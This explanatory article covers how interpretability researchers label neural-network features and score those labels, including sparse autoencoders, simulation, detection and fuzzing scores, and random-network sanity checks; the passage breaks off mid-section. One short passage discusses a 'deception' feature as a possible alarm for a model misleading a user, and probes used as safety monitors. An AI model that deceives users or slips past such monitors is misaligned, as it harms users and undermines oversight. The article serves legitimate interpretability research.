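# Predicting when a feature fires and knowing what it means

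## Features, activations and the labels people give them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. Much of its work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, concerns features, which are units inside the network that activate on some inputs and not on others. Researchers give each feature a short text description, or label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Someone who reads such a label can often predict which texts will activate the feature without necessarily knowing what the feature represents or what it does inside the network. The usual tests of labels mostly measure how well they support these predictions.

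### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this process as a running sum. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately, and the model adds both results to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

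A model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls them "long lists of numbers". Training sets the model's weights so that it predicts text well. Nobody assigns a meaning to any position in these lists, so researchers have to find any meaning afterwards.

A neuron is a single number inside a feed-forward block. It comes with two sets of weights. The model multiplies the incoming vector x by the neuron's input weights, entry by entry, adds up the products, and applies a function g that turns negative totals into zero or something close to it:

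activation = g(x · input weights)

The neuron fires on a token when its activation is above zero. The model then multiplies the neuron's output weights by the activation and adds the result to the running sum. The input weights determine when the neuron fires, and the output weights determine what its firing contributes to later layers and, through them, to the next token. The two sets of weights need not concern the same topic.

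Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, although early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One neuron in their own small language model fires for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server).

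The leading explanation for why one neuron fires for many concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, the network gives each concept its own direction, which is a combination of many neurons. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between these directions rarely cause problems because any one passage involves few of the concepts. But each neuron is part of many directions, so it fires for many concepts.

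Mixing unrelated inputs in one neuron can lower a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy calculation. Their model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both A and B, even if they have nothing in common.

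### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions, the obvious step is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction of length one, each f is a number that is zero or positive, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. The directions are the SAE's features, and f₁ is the activation of feature 1 on that token. The SAE computes each f much as a model computes a neuron's activation: it takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

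To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model's activation vectors have three dimensions and the SAE has a dictionary of five features. On some token, the activation vector is (3.2, 5.3, 1.6), and the SAE gives feature 1 an activation of 5, feature 2 an activation of 2, and the others zero.

| Part of the sum | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant b | – | – | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
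| Feature 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | (3.0, 4.0, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| Features 3, 4 and 5 | various | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Total | | | (3.1, 5.3, 1.7) |

The total is close to the true vector but not equal to it. On this token, features 1 and 2 fire and the other three do not.

Training pushes the SAE towards such sums with two penalties. The first is the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one (0.02 in the example). The second is the total of the feature activations (7 in the example) multiplied by a constant that the researchers choose, and it keeps most features at zero on most tokens. Neither penalty depends on what a feature means or on what the model goes on to write, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, a feature's effects on the output can serve as an independent check. They take no position on whether a model is in some deep sense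 made of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description after the fact.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

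Researchers use the word "feature" for SAE directions and often for single neurons too, since both yield a number for every token. Training does not name either one. For example, the feature that Templeton and colleagues call "Golden Gate Bridge" was initially just entry 31164353 in their largest dictionary.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers name a feature by looking at the text on which it fires. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, shows a feature that fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", "socks" in "knock their socks off", and "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus". Google DeepMind describes the feature as "apparently related to idioms". The word "apparently" is appropriate because the label is inferred from examples.

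The standard procedure automates this inference. The version that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built runs as follows:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large and varied body of text, here 10 million tokens, and record every feature's activation on every token.
2. For each feature, collect passages in which it fires, here 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
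3. Show the passages to another language model, the explainer, with the firing tokens marked and their activations written alongside.
4. Ask the explainer for a short phrase that fits what the passages have in common.

One feature fired in passages containing "will return to about its", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer's label described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

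Versions differ mainly in the second step. The simplest, called MaxAct, takes only the passages where the feature fires hardest. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which started this line of work in May 2023, used this method. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the OpenAI researchers ran 50,000 text examples through the model and gave the explainer the top 20 for each neuron. Bricken and colleagues preferred to sample weak firings as well as strong ones, since a neuron's strongest passages can share a theme that its weaker ones lack. In every version, a feature that never fires on the chosen text gets no label. Researchers call such features dead, though they might still fire on other text.

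Another model then uses only the explainer's phrase to predict when the feature fires, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

Features have to be labelled automatically because there are too many for people to label. OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model already old and small in 2023. Gemma Scope contains over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about 250 years of full-time work. The dictionaries have kept growing, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline can label a million features for $200. As a result, nobody reads most of the passages behind most labels, and a user typically sees a feature as a phrase and a score.

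The explainer receives the text on which a feature fires and a measure of how strongly it fires, but no information about what happens in the rest of the model when the feature fires. OpenAI listed this gap among the limits of its method.

### Interventions and probes

To find out what a feature does, researchers use interventions, changing its activation by hand and watching the output. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, and raising or lowering it to push the model's behaviour in some direction is called steering. To ablate a feature, Bricken and colleagues ran a passage through the model up to the relevant layer, split the activations there into features, subtracted the chosen feature's contribution, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then compared the probabilities of the following tokens with and without the feature. For steering, they gave the model the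 numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue, and held a feature that fires on Arabic script at its highest observed activation. If the feature promotes what its label names, Arabic characters should appear in the continuation.

A third kind of intervention moves an activation from one input to another. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes an example with a neuron whose label is about years. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replaces the neuron's activation with the one it takes when the prompt mentions 2001. If the model relies on this neuron to carry the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2002. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may still fire on years, but the model does not depend on it for this task.

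To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and then look for a direction that predicts it, whereas with an SAE they obtain a direction first and look for words afterwards. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes picking a layer, recording the activation vector for each of many inputs, and training an ordinary linear classifier to predict the property from the vector. The classifier learns one weight for each entry of the vector, so it too is a direction in the activation space, with a cut-off. Probes began as a way to find out what information a model's internal states contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and developers have since adapted them into safety monitors.

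A probe does not need an explainer, because its builders knew what they wanted to detect. But they can only search for properties they have thought of, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody expected. A working probe also shows only that the vector contains information about the property, but the model might not use that information.

### Three questions behind one label

People who see the label "idioms" beside a feature tend to assume it settles when the feature fires, what property of the text it responds to, and what it does to the output.

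Even in this small case, predicting when the feature fires doesn't settle what it means. The label might predict the firing well on ordinary text while the feature responds to figurative language in general, to fixed phrases of any kind, or to an informal tone. These occur together in most writing, so each would produce much the same firings. Distinguishing them requires unusual text, such as a new metaphor or a stock phrase with no figurative meaning, like "ladies and gentlemen".

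A correct answer to the second question does not answer the third. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might raise the probability that the next word begins with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases, and no number of passages with the full stops highlighted would show which was true. For this reason, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, generate separate output descriptions, which state what a feature makes the model more likely to write.

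Bricken and colleagues ask that people be able to interpret both when a feature is active and its downstream effects, and that the two interpretations agree. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses, and they test the same label both as a claim about when a feature fires and as a claim about what it causes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a description as a hypothesis. They hold that separate tests are needed to show that a feature predicts the sentiment of a text, that it allows a researcher to steer the sentiment of what the model writes, and that it plays a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment.

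These differences matter in practice to people who want to supervise AI systems. A feature labelled "deception" might fire when a model reads a novel about a swindler, when it is itself misleading a user, or both. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying, warn that knowing about lies differs from lying. Supervisors who want an alarm need a feature that fires on the model's own deception. If they want to prevent the deception by changing the feature, success also depends on how the feature affects the output.

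## How descriptions are scored by predicting activations

A feature's label, such as "idioms" or "deception", is a guess based on a few dozen passages. Researchers cannot check the guess directly, because they have no independent record of what each feature represents. But they can measure the feature's activation on any text, so they give the label to a language model, called the judge, and test how well it predicts the activations without seeing them.

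### Simulation scoring

OpenAI introduced this test for language models in 2023. It used GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, as both explainer and judge for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first wrote a description of a neuron from the excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly. Then, given only the description and some new excerpts, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

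The correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the judge's prediction, and ā and s̄ are the averages over all the tokens in the test, then:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, about 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when the judge tends to predict more firing where the feature fires less.

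Suppose a feature fires on the names of months, and the test sentence is "She moved in March and may leave by August." The feature also fires weakly on the verb "may", which is spelled like the month. The table compares predictions from two candidate descriptions.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of months" | Predicted from "capitalised words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 10 |
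| moved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| may | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and so do the predictions from "names of months". On "March", the real activation is 6 above its average and the prediction is 8 above, which adds 6 × 8 = 48 to the top of the formula. "August" adds 8 × 8 = 64. "May" adds nothing, because its real activation equals the average. Each of the other seven tokens adds (−2) × (−2) = 4. The top comes to 140 and the bottom to √(160 × 128), or about 143, so the score is 0.98.

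Given the description "capitalised words", the judge wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on "She", and the score falls to 0.73. Given a description such as "words about moving house", the judge would predict that the feature fires on "moved" and "leave", and the score would be −0.28.

Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If the judge had predicted 5 for each month instead of 10, the score would still be 0.98. A judge that finds the right tokens can score very well without accurately predicting how strongly the feature fires on them.

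The choice of test passages matters more. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and tested each description on ten 64-token fragments, five from among those that activated the feature most strongly and five chosen at random. They would prefer to use only random text if the sample were large enough. But a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of firing anywhere in ten random fragments, which total 640 tokens. If it never fires, the formula's denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Cunningham and colleagues therefore accepted a random fragment only if the feature's activation varied within it.

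This mixture gives strong firings far more weight than they have in ordinary text. It also leaves out the most common kind of passage, one where the feature never fires.

### What the first scores showed

The vast majority of the 2023 descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons out of 307,200, or about one in 300, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. It took that score to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity, and remarked that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when OpenAI used a more capable explainer, or when it asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

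Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran OpenAI's code and measured average scores on fresh samples. Descriptions that GPT-4 wrote with OpenAI's original prompt averaged 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons and 0.23 on neurons whose published scores were above 0.35. Some of the drop from the published scores probably comes from the judge, since Lee and colleagues had to use the weaker GPT-3.5. Some probably comes from selection, since a neuron is more likely to pass a cut-off if its first score was high by chance. A simulation score therefore depends on the judge and the test passages as well as on the description.

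A low score is also hard to interpret. The neuron may do nothing that a short phrase could capture, the explainer may have missed a real pattern, or the judge may have misapplied a good description. OpenAI's researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain, so the method was responsible for at least some of the low scores.

Some descriptions failed because they were too broad. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, first noticed this while studying what the team called the "don't stop" neuron. A similar case became the standard example of what simulation can miss.

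### Precision and recall

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published cheaper tests in July 2024 and released the code as a library, later named Delphi. Paulo and colleagues then described an expanded set. They treat a description as a classifier, a rule that sorts passages by whether they make the feature fire. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant passages activate an SAE feature, so they reason that telling firing from silence matters more than ranking strong firings above weak ones.

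A classifier can fail in two ways. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the description on which the feature really fires. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. EleutherAI illustrates them with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that a collection of text contains "stop" 100 times, 20 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't":

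| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 30 of 100, or 30% | 30 of 30, or 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 20 of 20, or 100% | 20 of 30, or 67% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 30 of 30, or 100% | 30 of 30, or 100% |

EleutherAI points out that simulation favours recall. A judge given only the description "the word 'stop'" can predict firing on every "stop" and get a high correlation, because the test includes few passages where that prediction would be wrong.

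### Detection, fuzzing and cheaper scores

For a detection score, the judge reads a description and a handful of whole passages and predicts which passages make the feature fire. For each feature, EleutherAI's first version used 50 passages that made the feature fire and 20 that didn't. To cover weak firings as well as strong ones, the researchers sorted the passages that made the feature fire by how strongly it fired, divided them into ten equal groups, and took five from each. They chose the 20 other passages at random from those where the feature didn't fire.

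Since there were more firing passages than silent ones, a judge could get 71% right by always answering yes. EleutherAI avoids this problem by reporting balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

A judge that always answers yes, or guesses at random, scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 passages of each kind, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

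In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some of the tokens marked and says whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires. EleutherAI's version uses 70 passages, all of which make the feature fire. The researchers mark 50 correctly, and in the other 20 they mark randomly chosen tokens where the feature doesn't fire.

Detection and fuzzing expose different errors. Suppose a feature fires on "the", but only in legal documents. The description "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing, because it is enough to tell correct marks from misplaced ones. It would do badly on detection, because almost every passage where the feature doesn't fire also contains "the". The description "legal documents" would do well on detection but would not help a judge identify which word should be marked. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

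Both cost much less than simulation, in which the judge predicts a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each. The judge is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, except in the last row, where a much smaller model compares the texts.

| Score | Judge's task | Errors that lower the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict an activation for every token | Wrong tokens, or wrong relative strengths, in passages where the feature fires | $3,600 to $18,700 |
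| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marks are on the right tokens | Wrong tokens within a passage | $676 |
| Detection | Decide whether a whole passage makes the feature fire | Wrong kinds of passage | $588 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar the description is to each passage | Description unlike the passages in content | $50 |

Embedding scores use a model that turns text into vectors, giving similar vectors to texts with similar content. The score is high if the description's vector is closer to those of passages where the feature fires than to those of passages where it doesn't.

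Surprisal scoring measures whether the description makes a passage easier to predict. For each passage x, the judge computes the probability of the text after reading the description z, and again after reading a fixed dummy description z₀. The value of the description for that passage is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good description should have a higher value for passages where the feature fires than for passages where it doesn't. The final score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen passage where the feature fires gets a higher value than a randomly chosen passage where it doesn't, so chance gives 0.5.

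EleutherAI also tried generation, in which a model uses a description to write ten passages meant to activate the feature, and the researchers count how many do. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the passages failed to activate the feature. The model that wrote them may have been too weak, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context. Even a perfect result would not test recall, because a model that has read "the word 'stop'" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and never try "won't stop". Paulo and colleagues' remaining test, intervention scoring, concerns a feature's effects on the output rather than its activations.

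Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human opinion by having people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the features' passages, with the activations visible, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully accurate. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. This agreement supports the scores as measures of fit, but the raters knew no more than the judge did about what each feature does in the network.

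Fuzzing led, but when EleutherAI's researchers looked through individual features in 2024, they found that the judge did well on correctly marked passages and failed completely on those with misplaced marks. They suspected that the task was too hard for the judge.

The tests also showed that descriptions depend heavily on the examples given to the explainer. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only a feature's strongest passages, it wrote short, specific descriptions that were good at excluding passages where the feature was silent but missed many of the weaker firings. When they sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, the descriptions covered more of the firings but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that uses only the strongest passages would not reveal the missed weaker firings.

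Detection scores are higher for some kinds of unit than for others. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a small language model whose design allows only a few neurons to fire at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of these neurons, then predicted which of 20 new passages would make each one fire. Half of the passages did, and 87% of its predictions were right. For ordinary models, in which most neurons are active most of the time, accuracy was between 57% and 67%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

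### How good prediction has become

Descriptions of neurons in a large modern model do far better than OpenAI's did in 2023. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their explainers are AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it, whereas OpenAI's explainer saw only a fixed set of passages. The paper reports three tests of the descriptions.

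In the first test, detection, a judge read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the non-firing passages were random text.

The second replaces the 2023 correlation score with a measure of how much the judge's errors affect the model. The researchers ablate a neuron, which damages the model's predictions. They then substitute the judge's predicted activations for the real ones and measure how much of the damage disappears. The predicted activations undid 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if ablation did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were restorable, the predicted activations would undo about 5.8. Errors therefore count more where the model depends heavily on the neuron.

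This is still a test of prediction, even though it involves an intervention. The judge supplies only how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron's output weights, which are left unchanged, determine how that activation affects the rest of the model. A judge with no information about the neuron's effects could therefore undo all the damage if it predicted the activations correctly.

In the third test, a model used the description to write new text, and this text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire, and a large improvement on the descriptions that failed EleutherAI's generation test in 2024. The test cannot show that they cover everything else that does.

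The simulation result applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, since these neurons can also take large negative values. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. It is therefore reasonable to describe the strong activations first, but the weaker ones can be about something broader. Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, mentions a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly for voyages in general and for steam engines.

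Nick Cammarata worked on both OpenAI's 2023 project and the Goodfire study, and the essay shows how much the results have changed. The 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a related model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative ends separately. The two percentages measure different things, and Cammarata warns that the newer one depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job, but the change is far too large for those choices to explain all of it. Cammarata credits better tools and modern models, whose neurons are easier to describe.

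The 95% figure comes from an easy test, because most random passages have nothing in common with the ones that make a particular neuron fire. A judge could reject them with only a rough idea of the topic. It would need a more exact description to distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from similar ones that don't, and accuracy against random text indicates little about how well it would do that.

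Random text is also ordinary text, whereas safety researchers often care about unusual situations. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) raises this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work. One of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, including in situations unlike the training data. OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

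### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this story to define a kind of false finding in which researchers apply their full method to a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

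For language models, the obvious dead salmon is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so it cannot contain concepts acquired from text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of several versions of each:

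- the normal, trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size, with or without the table of token vectors at its input;
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

From each SAE they took 100 features at random. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and then judged them by fuzzing and detection.

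The trained and random networks received similar AUROC scores across model sizes and layers, and these scores were very different from those of the control, where the judge had little information to use. The result held when the researchers changed the size of the SAEs and when they trained some of them on ten times as much data.

These descriptions can be accurate because a random network still treats each word consistently. It gives "trainers" the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a direction for "trainers". Random weights need not destroy such directions. If a vector is the sum of two features,

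x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂

then multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the activations f₁ and f₂ are the same. A real network also contains steps that are not simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with such steps may make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which explanation matters more in full-sized models.

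The features themselves look different. In the largest Pythia model before training, the three passages that most strongly activate one feature all contain the word "trainers", but they are about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. The untrained network cannot distinguish these meanings. Other features in the random networks fire on "papers", "small" or "tasks".

Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how widely each feature's activation spreads over tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the spread, or entropy, is −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ. It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "trainers" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had features that fired on a wide variety of tokens and still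 matched their descriptions well.

Defenders of SAEs accepted the data but disputed its implications. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE …*, a forum discussion of the salmon comparison, several replies attribute the result to the scoring method. A feature that fires on a single word is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so it earns a high score whether or not the network has learned anything. One reply also points out that Bricken and colleagues had already run this check in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a random version of their small model. They found many single-word features, as well as features they could not sensibly interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the word statistics of the text alone.

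The salmon comparison makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what trained networks have learned. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" deserves its high score because it predicts when the feature fires. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has uncovered something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting how far the trained network's results exceed the copy's.

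In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. Using descriptions of these features, GPT-4o-mini distinguished passages that activate a feature from random ones with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normal SAE.

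This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that meets this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore change these features' directions substantially, and the SAE could also learn when each feature should fire. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the weights that determine when each feature fires at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

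## Sorting inputs, stating a rule and stating the right rule

English speakers say "a big green ball" and "an old wooden door", and they notice at once that "a green big ball" sounds wrong, but most couldn't state the rule they follow. Someone with only these examples might propose that the shorter adjective comes first, which fits the examples but fails on "an enormous red ball". A better rule orders adjectives by type, with size and age before colour and material.

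Someone studying a feature can have some of the same three abilities without the others: sorting inputs into those that make the feature fire and those that don't, stating a rule that sorts the available data, and stating the right rule. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all start from a description, so they cannot measure sorting on its own.

### Sorting without a description

Experiments with image models show that people can sort inputs without a description. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied units of Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

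Ten people did this for 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images that a computer had optimised to activate the unit. With no reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, people who saw a single strongly activating photograph chose correctly 73% of the time, and people who knew nothing about neural networks did as well as experts.

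Participants may still have silently put a rule into words. In interviews, they said they looked for colours, edges and small objects, and the hardest units tended to be those whose reference images matched no common human concept. But four participants said that their first "gut feeling" was more reliable, and Borowski and colleagues were often surprised by correct choices that they couldn't explain.

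These scores come from the easiest comparison, between images at opposite extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on 767 units from nine models with more than 1,900 online participants. Average accuracy with photographs was about 80%. For two of the models, they then replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, although the reference images were the same.

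People who can pick the right image may not know which part of it matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) asked participants to predict how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with no reference images.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, brought this approach to SAE features in language models. They call a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish the inputs that activate it from those that don't, whether or not the person can explain how. Their main test, intruder detection, works as follows:

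1. Take four passages of 32 tokens that make the feature fire, all with activations of similar strength, and mark the tokens where it fires.
2. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one, and mark some of its tokens at random.
3. Ask a person or a language model to find the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model. They averaged 64%, where chance is 20%, and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so much the same features were easy or hard for both.

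Some intruders may have stood out because their marks fell on arbitrary words. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to a model of proteins and reduces this problem by copying the pattern of marks from a real example onto the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose's other method is an embedding score that uses example passages in place of a description. For a new passage, it computes

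average similarity to firing passages − average similarity to silent passages

and the feature scores well if this difference reliably separates new firing passages from new silent ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores, so a program that only compares vectors can do much of the sorting. It needed training first, on about 300 features whose descriptions had scored well. Without that training, the correlation was 0.42.

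Sorting from examples and sorting from a description give related but different results. Across the 105 features, human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Some of that difference is probably because the marks are shown in intruder detection and fuzzing but not in detection. A low detection score is therefore weak evidence that people couldn't recognise the feature's inputs.

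A rule can even sort test items without using any information about the feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with their descriptions and scores. Because of how the software built the tests, passages with misplaced marks had 3.6 marks on average, while correctly marked passages had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. This rule used the expected number of marks on the misplaced items, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

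The judges probably weren't counting marks, since the one Chen retested scored about the same without the cue. But the test could not show that a high score depended on the description. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get without using the description.

### Stating a rule that fits the data

If someone puts a rule into words, other people can check it, use it to search for similar features, and apply it to inputs unlike the examples. But the rule can be false even if it fits every item in a test.

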